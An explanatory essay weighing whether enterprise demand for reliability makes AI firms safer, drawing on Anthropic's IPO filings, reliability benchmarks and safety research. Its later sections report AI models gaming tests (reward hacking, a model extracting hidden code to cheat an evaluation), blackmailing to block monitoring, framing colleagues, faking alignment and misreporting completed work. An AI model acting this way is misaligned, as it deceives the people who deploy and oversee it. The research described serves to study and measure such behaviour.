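# Do enterprise customers' demands for reliability push AI firms toward safety?

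## What is the argument, and what worry does it answer?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. These model providers have two broad groups of customers. Consumers use a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, for free or for a monthly fee. Business customers, or enterprise customers, buy AI for their own work or build it into what they sell, and a business that uses a provider's model for either purpose is called a downstream firm. Government agencies also buy AI, under their own rules. People who follow the industry disagree about whether money from businesses and governments makes providers more careful than they would otherwise be. The disagreement starts from a worry about how the need for money affects a company.

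Training models costs billions of dollars and investors want a return, so the worry is that a provider short of money will be tempted to maximise the time people spend in its product or to cut testing. More time in the product means more attention to sell to advertisers. By February 2026 OpenAI had begun to show advertisements to ChatGPT's free users and to subscribers on its cheapest plan, according to the Fortune reporter Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. Anthropic argues in a company post, *Claude is a space to think*, that advertising rewards long and frequent conversations, while the most useful one may be short. Cutting testing is tempting because a model still in testing earns nothing and a rival may launch first. According to *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile from May 2024, Anthropic finished its first chatbot in the summer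 of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT some three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions.

### The argument in five links

The counter-argument accepts that the pressure is real and disputes where it leads. It is a chain:

1. Pressure to earn revenue leads AI firms to business and government buyers.
2. These buyers want dependable systems and fear liability for what goes wrong.
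3. They can tell careful suppliers from careless ones.
4. They pay the careful suppliers more, or leave the others.
5. What suppliers improve in response also reduces harm to everyone else.

Much of this describes ordinary procurement, the rules and checks by which an organisation selects suppliers and contracts with them. A company that lets a model prepare its accounts is still responsible for them. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, gives the fullest version of the argument in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy* (2025). It argues that a finance chief will not let AI close the books if it might falsify them, and that a compliance chief wants an explanation before a model handles regulated data. Wrong financial reports bring audits and penalties, and bad hiring decisions bring lawsuits. Buyers consider these risks before they deploy anything, so a supplier that cannot reassure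 them does not get past the demonstration stage.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user asked, across repeated runs and changed conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to anyone, including people who are not party to the sale. Business customers pay for reliability, so the last step of the argument holds only if their spending also makes AI systems somewhat safer.

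The conclusion fails if any one link fails. If advertising is the most profitable business, the provider never comes under pressure from enterprise buyers. If buyers care more about price or raw capability than about dependability, they will choose suppliers on those grounds. If they cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones, a supplier that only promises care can charge the same as one that has spent money on it, so that spending only lowers profit. Buyers who can tell the difference may still stay with a careless supplier because switching is expensive. And even if the other links hold, people other than the customers gain nothing if suppliers fix only the faults that annoy customers.

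A chain of five links like this one is less likely to hold than any single link. If, for illustration, each link had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The real links are not independent, and they can hold to different degrees. For example, a hospital may check its suppliers closely while a small software firm hardly checks them at all. If a link broke, customers would not be giving AI firms a reason to take care, but other reasons would remain, such as the law and the convictions of the people who run the firms.

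### Three kinds of harm

How much work the fifth link has to do depends on who gets hurt.

Some failures hurt the customer. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, once let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the vending machines in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Fortune editor Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the model told staff to pay into an account that did not exist, gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its shoppers, and stocked tungsten cubes. The shop's owner bore the losses. An owner who loses money this way has good reason to complain or buy elsewhere, so the argument depends little on the fifth link here.

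Other harms fall on people outside the transaction. Economists call these harms externalities, and neither buyer nor seller has to take them into account. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the intrusions succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, which took the case from the company's own filing to investors. The victims were harmed by someone else's use of Claude Code, not by the failure of a product they had bought from Anthropic. For the attackers, the tool was reliable at least some of the time, because it did what they asked.

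Severe risks are risks of very large harm from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks, or AI systems that people can no longer control. The standard example is a terrorist who gets working instructions for a biological weapon from a model. Most of the victims would again be third parties, but the scale changes the incentives because no refund or damages award could cover the loss, and no customer will have experienced the failure beforehand and learned to avoid products prone to it. Severe risks differ from ordinary third-party harm in degree, and an intrusion that shut down a national power grid would count as severe.

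### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this argument for years. He and six other former OpenAI employees started the company in part because they thought OpenAI put commercial products ahead of safety. At a Washington conference in June 2024, he told enterprise and public-sector buyers that he saw no conflict between making models safe and having the best model, CIO Dive reported. By December 2025 he was telling Kahn of "synergies" between the company's safety work and what enterprises wanted. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said.

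He also answered the worry directly with a point about incentives. Companies that make their money from consumers, he said, tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He named "AI slop" (cheap machine-made content) and chatbots that play the part of a girlfriend as the results. He had no objection to such products in principle, but doubted that the incentives would lead companies to make good versions of them. TechRadar's *Either you betray your values or you become irrelevant* picked up a Bloomberg interview in which he drew the same contrast and spoke of the need for a business model that fits one's values.

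The claim about wider harm is usually the shortest part of these statements. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarized Amodei's version in one sentence, saying that enterprises want models that people can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. Kahn partly explains how this would work. Two of Anthropic's main lines of research are alignment, which tries to make models follow human intentions, and interpretability, which tries to work out why a model produces a given output. Businesses want both for their own reasons, so the same research budget could meet customers' demands and help avoid disaster.

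Anthropic uses this argument in its sales material. *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated brochure from the period of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, restates findings from safety research as business risks. It presents reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task's test without doing the task as intended, as the danger that a model will hide its own underperformance from management. It presents research on deception as the danger that a model will withhold information from its operators. It promises fewer public-relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. The brochure also quotes a vice-president at nCino, a customer, who said that one of the first things his company asked providers about was their trust and security policy. The quote is some evidence that buyers ask about such policies, but it is weak evidence about buyers in general because a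 seller picks the customers it quotes.

Investors in Anthropic make the strongest version of the argument. Lightspeed, which holds a stake in the company, argued in October 2025 that safety speeds up sales, and cited cybersecurity as a precedent. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. Rubrik, a data-management company in Lightspeed's portfolio, had built security into its product early. Lightspeed says Rubrik's customers restored operations within minutes of attacks while others faced weeks of downtime, and Rubrik's revenue passed $1 billion. The precedent fits the argument well in one respect, because the same failure hurt both the pipeline's owner and the drivers who ran out of fuel, so protecting the customer would have protected the public. It doesn't cover a tool that works perfectly for its buyer but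 injures someone else.

Lightspeed's main example from the AI industry is Claude Code, whose annualised sales passed $500 million within three months. Lightspeed attributes this growth to companies' trust that the tool will not corrupt their code. Kahn offers a simpler explanation, that Claude has won enterprise customers largely because it does better than rivals at tasks they care about, especially coding. The design company Figma, for example, chose Claude for a new product because of the quality of the code it wrote. Kahn also found more direct support for the argument from an executive at the software company Salesforce, who said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it closer to Anthropic because they thought the model more secure. TIME noted that Salesforce is an investor in Anthropic.

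Everyone quoted so far in favour of the argument gains if people believe it. Amodei has the most to gain. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and each of its seven founders then held a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Having an interest in a claim does not make it false, and these people see more customer contracts than any outsider does. Their statements are best read as hypotheses from well-informed advocates.

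Anthropic's history is also weaker evidence that customers' demands make firms safer than it first appears. Amodei told Kahn that the founders had no idea at the start how they would make money. Because the safety work came before the customers, this history may show that care can sell, but it does not show that buyers' demands produce it. Better evidence would come from firms that were founded without a commitment to safety and became more careful because customers insisted.

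Anthropic makes a similar but separate claim about what it calls a "race to the top", in which one company commits to safety rules, rivals feel pressure to match them, and governments eventually write them into law. TIME reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released policies similar to Anthropic's. The pressure here comes from competitors and regulators, so it could work even if no customer asked about safety.

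### Who doubts it

Amodei's own comments have given the doubters support. In February 2026 he said that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made things harder. Quiroz-Gutierrez took this as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety and profit. Amodei's remark is compatible with the argument if only some safety work pays for itself, but the argument then depends on which work does.

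The most direct sceptic is Dubach (2026), an investment writer, who thinks in *Two Anthropics* that safety most likely constrains Anthropic and gives it no lasting advantage over competitors. He argues that it slows some products and narrows the range of customers the company can serve, and he expects less constrained rivals to gain ground. He relies heavily on evidence from political fights, including one with the US Department of Defense over limits on military use, and says little about what ordinary corporate buyers reward. Kahn raises a difficulty closer to the fourth link. Rivals' models are considerably cheaper than Claude, and although most enterprises will now pay extra for a slight gain in accuracy, that could change as those models catch up.

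Anthropic's sale of shares raised further doubts. Legal experts told NPR they fear that shareholders' demands will cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. One of them, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, imagined a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, and pointed out that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust that is meant to protect the company's mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discusses the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. He thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, that counts somewhat against the idea that safety is good business, since a firm that expected customers to repay those costs would have less reason to play them down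 to investors. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) emphasises Anthropic's warning that it may not achieve its stated purpose, but this is weaker evidence because cautious lawyers put such sentences in most prospectuses.

Two other pressures could cancel the effect of careful buyers even if all five links held. One is the incentive to keep consumers engaged. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. The Decoder recalled that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once shared the concerns about advertising in chatbots, before the company went ahead with it. Consumers also matter to companies that focus on business customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* highlighted a passage of the S-1 in which Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people try Claude on their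 own and then press for it at work. In the same filing, the company concedes that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health.

The other counterweight is business customers' demand for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools, such as running code or sending messages. An agent saves labour because nobody has to approve each step, but for the same reason it can stray outside its authorised scope (the systems, data and actions it has permission to use) before anyone notices. Anthropic told investors that its models might gain access to third parties' systems against a user's intent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors' money to build increasingly autonomous systems, even though it concedes that its safety work may not keep up with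 what they can do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a related warning that such systems could do harm "at scale without human intervention". Amodei has argued that enterprise customers drive the development of smarter AI more effectively than consumers do, as The Decoder reported from an interview in July 2025. He was arguing for selling to businesses, but his point also means that the buyers who are supposed to reward care are also paying for more powerful systems.

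## Does the need for revenue lead AI firms to business customers?

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to disclose its finances before it could sell shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

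Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from organisations. Customers that spend at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of first-half revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*, and few private individuals spend that much on AI. An estimate in EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts the business share at 80%. EMARKETER also notes that Anthropic has stayed out of image generators, AI browsers and shopping tools, which OpenAI and Google have pursued.

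The first step of the argument also includes government buyers, but contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which draws on a draft prospectus seen by Reuters. Anthropic warned in the same draft that officials' opinion of the company could affect its commercial customers and partners too. Governments may therefore have more influence over Anthropic than their spending suggests, but the need for revenue has not led the company to them.

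### How Anthropic charges, and whom it depends on

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for what they use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. In 2025 usage brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Usage made up roughly 83% of that total, and 83% again in the first half of 2026. The split between usage and subscriptions does not exactly match the split between businesses and consumers, since a company can buy subscriptions for its staff and an individual programmer can pay by the token.

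Metered billing ties the provider's income to the amount of work that customers give the model. A person on a flat monthly fee pays the same for one question as for a thousand, though each question adds to the provider's costs. A company on metered billing that extends a coding tool from ten programmers to a thousand might pay a hundred times as much. Anthropic's S-1 measures this growth by net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. The figure was about 900% in September 2026. This means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900, counting those who had cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

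Metered billing gives AI firms a mixed incentive to make their models reliable. Customers who trust a model give it more work, and many can stop paying if it disappoints them. Many of Anthropic's main customers have no long-term contract, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. But customers also pay for failed attempts. If an agent needs three attempts to fix a bug, the customer pays for roughly three times as many tokens as it would for one. A customer that tracks its cost per finished task will eventually notice and compare rivals, but one that tracks only usage may not. Metered billing therefore rewards reliability only to the extent that customers measure results.

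Even customers with no contract binding them to an AI supplier may find it hard to leave. ITPro cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, in which 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day. Zapier has some interest in the subject because it sells software that connects other companies' products.

A few customers supply a large share of Anthropic's revenue. In 2025, two customers that Anthropic did not name each accounted for 12% of revenue, or about $550 million. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer exceeded 10%, though the five largest still made up about a quarter of revenue. If a customer of that size asked for more testing, Anthropic would have a strong reason to agree, but the same is true of a request for a lower price or an earlier release.

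Amazon and Google complicate the argument that careful buyers put pressure directly on model providers, because many buyers reach Anthropic through them. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through their cloud marketplaces, where companies already buy computing services, and cloud providers' share was 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the platforms about $351 million in fees for 2025, or some 16 cents per dollar of those sales. Both companies are much larger than Anthropic and have their own interests. They collect customers' bills on Anthropic's behalf, but they also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

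### Why individual users still matter

Individual users still matter to Anthropic because some of them bring Claude to work. Anthropic calls individual users its "top-of-funnel engine" in its S-1. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, it says use then spreads from one person to a team and then to the whole organisation. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom told investors much the same about their free versions.

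Anthropic has a fairly small consumer audience. EMARKETER expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. The distinction between Anthropic's consumer and business products is also fading. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers worth $100,000 or more used at least one of Anthropic's own applications as well as its developer platform, up from around 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

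This route into companies weakens the argument a little, because it starts with an employee who already likes the product. Lightspeed's typical buyer is a finance or compliance chief who wants proof before anything goes live, but by the time the compliance chief gets involved, colleagues may already be relying on the product. The formal check may still be strict, but it comes after the employee has chosen the model for other reasons, such as how pleasant or clever it seemed.

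### OpenAI and the firms with other money

OpenAI grew mainly by selling to consumers. In May 2025, OpenAI seemed to be leaning towards consumers and Anthropic towards businesses, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report. Claude then had about 2% of ChatGPT's traffic, which suggests that Anthropic may have focused on businesses partly because OpenAI had already won over consumers.

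In late 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of about $13 billion for the year, including $1.8 billion from its API, which other firms' software uses to call its models, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor*. The API's share, about 14%, understates how much of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, because companies also buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their staff. The same article put Anthropic's projected API revenue for 2025 at $3.8 billion, which agrees with the usage revenue Anthropic later disclosed, so the projections were accurate for at least one of the two firms.

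These numbers are too old to show whether OpenAI has since moved towards businesses. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it has not had to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's. Its choices matter more for the first link than Anthropic's do, because it had a huge consumer business to give up. If OpenAI moved computing power from popular consumer products to business and coding tools because money was short, that would be strong evidence that financial pressure changes which customers a firm pursues. Closing an unpopular consumer product would be much weaker evidence, since firms do that anyway.

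OpenAI's case suggests that the need for revenue can lead AI firms to advertisers as well as to business customers. In late 2025 the company expected to use up $14 billion in cash during 2026 and $115 billion in total by 2029, DonanımHaber reported. By February 2026 it was showing advertisements to ChatGPT's large audience, though the need for money was probably not the only reason.

The link is weaker still for firms that can pay for their models with other income. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Google's cloud business also sells Google's models to companies and earns fees when those companies buy Claude. SpaceX, which owns the model provider xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It also rents computing power to Anthropic. All three firms may want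 business customers, but they can run a model at a loss for years without them.

### What a shortage of money would change

Anthropic is not currently short of money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and, as thezvi points out, still had most of it. In November its share offering and related private sales raised more than $107 billion.

Anthropic's obligations are larger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, so the commitments equal some 13 years of sales. Anthropic can cancel some of the deals, such as a lease from SpaceX that it can end from 2027 with 90 days'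 notice. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) explains that it must pay for the rest whether or not it uses the computing power.

These contracts put more direct pressure on the company than shareholders' votes do, because the company must pay its data-centre bills however the founders vote. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them to move the company into a different market.

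If investors stopped supplying new money, a provider would first have to ask which products cover their computing costs. Free users bring in no direct revenue, and flat-fee subscribers are profitable only if they don't use the product too heavily. The provider can charge metered customers more per token than it spends producing one, so that each extra task helps cover its other costs. If chips were also scarce, the provider would have good reason to move them from free users to businesses, which is consistent with the first link.

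Metered prices do not guarantee a profit, however. In 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 in direct costs for each dollar of revenue, a gross margin of minus 94%, according to DonanımHaber. Its computing and infrastructure costs later fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, The Indian Express reports. These costs include training new models as well as running existing ones, so they cannot be used to work out how much each product earns.

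The provider would also care how quickly each kind of revenue could grow. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, much faster than OpenAI's, but from a small base. It added about $4.2 billion, while OpenAI, the consumer-led firm, expected to add around $9 billion to the $3.7 billion it had made in 2024. In 2026, however, Anthropic made more in the third quarter alone than OpenAI had expected to make in all of 2025. Sales to businesses can therefore grow fast enough to matter to a firm with very large bills.

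Growth can also slow suddenly. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The loss came mainly from expensive short-term computing contracts and a charge for matching employees' donations. The explanations offered for the slower growth have little to do with how careful the company is. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may have forced Anthropic to lower its own prices, and thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's.

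Advertising could look better than selling to businesses to a firm that already has a large audience. If advertisers paid, say, $10 a year for each of OpenAI's 800 million weekly users, OpenAI would bring in $8 billion a year without having to persuade those users to pay or wait for a procurement department to approve a contract. Anthropic has far fewer users to offer advertisers, so the same need for money pushes it more strongly towards business customers.

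That could change if business demand fell. Customers without long-term contracts might cut their spending in the same downturn that scared off investors, and Anthropic would still owe money for unused computing power. Serving more consumers with that spare capacity would cost little extra. Anthropic has argued publicly against advertising in chatbots, but in those conditions it would face financial pressure to change its position.

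## How far do reliability and safety overlap?

The last step of the argument depends on how far reliability and safety go together. Safety engineers were studying this question in other machines long before language models existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a book about accidents in complex systems, Leveson (2011) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Neither property implies the other. For example, a chemical plant can produce chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood.

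Her account of the Mars Polar Lander shows how an accident can happen when no part fails. The spacecraft's legs produced normal electrical noise as they unfolded. The software treated the noise as a sign of landing, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked reliably, but the designers had not thought about how the two would interact.

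Reliability depends on the requirements, and the customer largely sets those for an AI model in use. A model that writes a convincing fake invoice every time a swindler asks for one is reliable but unsafe. An AI support agent that passes a third of refund requests to a human because it is unsure of the rules is unreliable, since its owner paid for automation and isn't getting much of it. It is still safe as far as refunds go, because it doesn't pay anyone the wrong amount.

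Reliability and safety can also conflict. In Leveson's example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often but causes more damage when it does, because the pressure inside is higher. Similarly, a company that trusts a more dependable AI agent may stop checking its work, so the agent's mistakes, though rarer, could spread further before anyone notices.

### How researchers measure an agent's reliability

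The most thorough recent attempt to measure reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton paper by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). It divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics, drawing on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out the same way. For each task the main metric is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in every run scores 1, and so does one that fails in every run. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36.
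- **Robustness** is how much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers reworded instructions, renamed data fields and made tools fail on purpose.
- **Predictability** is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that says it is 90% sure and then fails loses far more points than one that said 50%.
- **Severity** is how much damage the failures do. The score is 1 minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average seriousness of the breaches.

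The paper's last dimension, "safety", covers only the damage an agent does while failing at a legitimate task, which is much narrower than the absence of unacceptable harm to anyone. The researchers leave it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would otherwise get a respectable average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period. It rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks, although accuracy improved much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rule-breaking fell markedly in the newest models, and confidence also matched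 results more closely. They think this uneven progress suggests that developers trained for some dimensions of reliability and neglected others.

Anthropic's supporters often claim that its safety work makes Claude predictable enough for businesses. VentureBeat argued this partly on the grounds that the tools that detect deception inside a model also detect inconsistent behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models were better than others at judging their own chances of success, but that the leading providers had similar overall reliability. If Anthropic's safety research made its products much more dependable than its rivals', overall reliability should have differed more. The test was limited, since it used two sets of tasks and relied on another AI model to judge rule-breaking. It also did not measure how much a model's behaviour changes from one version to the next, which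 was a large part of VentureBeat's case.

### What small error rates add up to

Businesses have good reason to pay for reliability improvements that look tiny. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 98% of the time, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step prevents about nine in ten failures.

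The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and at a constant rate. Toby Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under that model, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes. He later concluded that the risk of failure per minute probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the usual data cannot establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the average risk across them can fall even when the risk does not fall within any single task. The 20-step figures are best treated as an illustration of how errors compound.

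Repetition matters too, since a business may run the same process thousands of times. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in 80% of them would succeed eight times in a row only 17% of the time (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure for agents that counts a task as completed only if every run succeeds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If the runs had been independent, it would have completed about 2% in all eight.

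Newer models show the same pattern. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times. A program checked whether each run had changed the right records and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. If every run had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of tasks on all 20. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which a careful buyer can identify and avoid giving to the agent.

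A buyer who looks only at single runs may miss large differences between models. Kimi-K3, which anyone can download, scored 57.4% on single runs, nine percentage points behind Claude Opus 5. On the tougher measure it scored 17.6%, 30 points behind.

Success rates also leave out the cost of each failure. Two agents might each fail in 2% of tasks. When the first fails, it stops and leaves the job undone, which costs its owner $100. When the second fails, it deletes records, which costs $50,000. The expected loss is $2 a task for the first agent and $1,000 for the second, so a buyer who understood the risk would pay up to $998 more per task for the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern in practice, with most agent failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

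The customer has less reason to pay extra if other people bear the loss. Suppose the records hold private information about members of the public, who suffer $45,000 of the $50,000 in damage. The customer's own expected loss from the second agent is now $100 a task, and it would pay only $98 extra for the first agent. The total harm is unchanged, but the customer has about a tenth of the incentive to prevent it.

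Both kinds of failure occurred in the simulated business tasks. In some failed runs, the agent looked up everything it needed but never made the refund or booking. In others, it changed the wrong record, sometimes while telling the user that everything was fine. Wrong changes were the main fault in 2% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs, or roughly one in 150 of all its runs. Most of the other failures began with a tool error or a failed search that the agent did not recover from.

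### Reward hacking as a shared problem

Reward hacking is the strongest case of overlap, because customers dislike it for their own reasons. In programming, a model can cheat by writing code that ends the program before any test runs, or code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Either looks like finished work until it is run on real data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes reward hacking to developers training models on a simple score that stands in for complicated human goals, which a model can raise without meeting those goals.

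In November 2025 Anthropic published research suggesting that models' habit of cheating on coding tasks is also a safety problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks that left room for cheating, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved outside those tasks, pretending to share their developers' aims, sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. If this also happens in ordinary training, a provider that pleases programmers by stopping its models from cheating also makes those models less likely to deceive or sabotage anyone else.

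Jose and Stastny (2026), two researchers outside Anthropic, have since reproduced the main result in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and gave it hints about the available loopholes. As a control, they trained other copies with the loopholes closed. They then put the models in situations that gave them an incentive to misbehave in other ways. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, a trading assistant could gain a bigger role by framing a human colleague for breaking securities law.

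By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their wider misbehaviour increased as they learned to cheat, but there was no such increase in runs where the model never learned to. This supports the idea that learning to cheat caused the wider misbehaviour.

Jose and Stastny also tested a remedy from Anthropic's paper that complicates the case for overlap. During training, they told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. A developer can therefore remove the wider danger without fixing the customer's problem. Customers' complaints push providers to stop the cheating itself, which helps everyone, but a provider worried only about wider misbehaviour could use this remedy instead. The remedy may not be dependable, since another team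 found no measurable benefit from it in the models it tested.

The link between cheating and wider misbehaviour also varies in strength. Hints and impossible tests make cheating much more likely than it would be in most commercial training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of the company's o3-mini model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and all of them scored 0% on the paper's main measure of wider misbehaviour. On a subtler measure, the cheating model became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less so. Together, the studies make it likely that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct, but they do not show how often it does in the models that businesses buy.

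Cheating also spoils measurements that buyers and safety researchers both use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

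The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs. When it counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it discarded the runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. They would therefore have been of little use to a company deciding whether to give the model a week-long job, or to a researcher judging how dangerous the model might be. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

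Other safety research also has commercial uses. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways to train models on human preferences. The main technique in this area began as a safety method and also made chatbots more helpful. Only one paper involved building small examples of misbehaving models to study them, and none dealt with the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to do either kind of work. The count leaves out unpublished research and anything published after July 2024, such as Anthropic's work on reward hacking.

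### Where the overlap ends

Some safe behaviour makes a model seem less reliable to the customer. If a fraudster's agent refused to help with a fraud, it would protect the victims, but the fraudster would see the refusal as a fault. If the agent instead followed instructions the same way every time, coped with rewording and predicted when it was likely to fail, it would have the first three qualities that Rabanser and colleagues measure. Their study does not cover compliance with harmful requests, and they warn that a consistent, robust agent can still pursue the wrong goals.

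A bank is better off if models refuse to help people defraud it, but it never sees those refusals. It does complain, though, when the same filter blocks its own fraud team. In Leveson's starker example of the trade-off between safety and reliability, the best protections against accidentally detonating a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when its owner wants it to.

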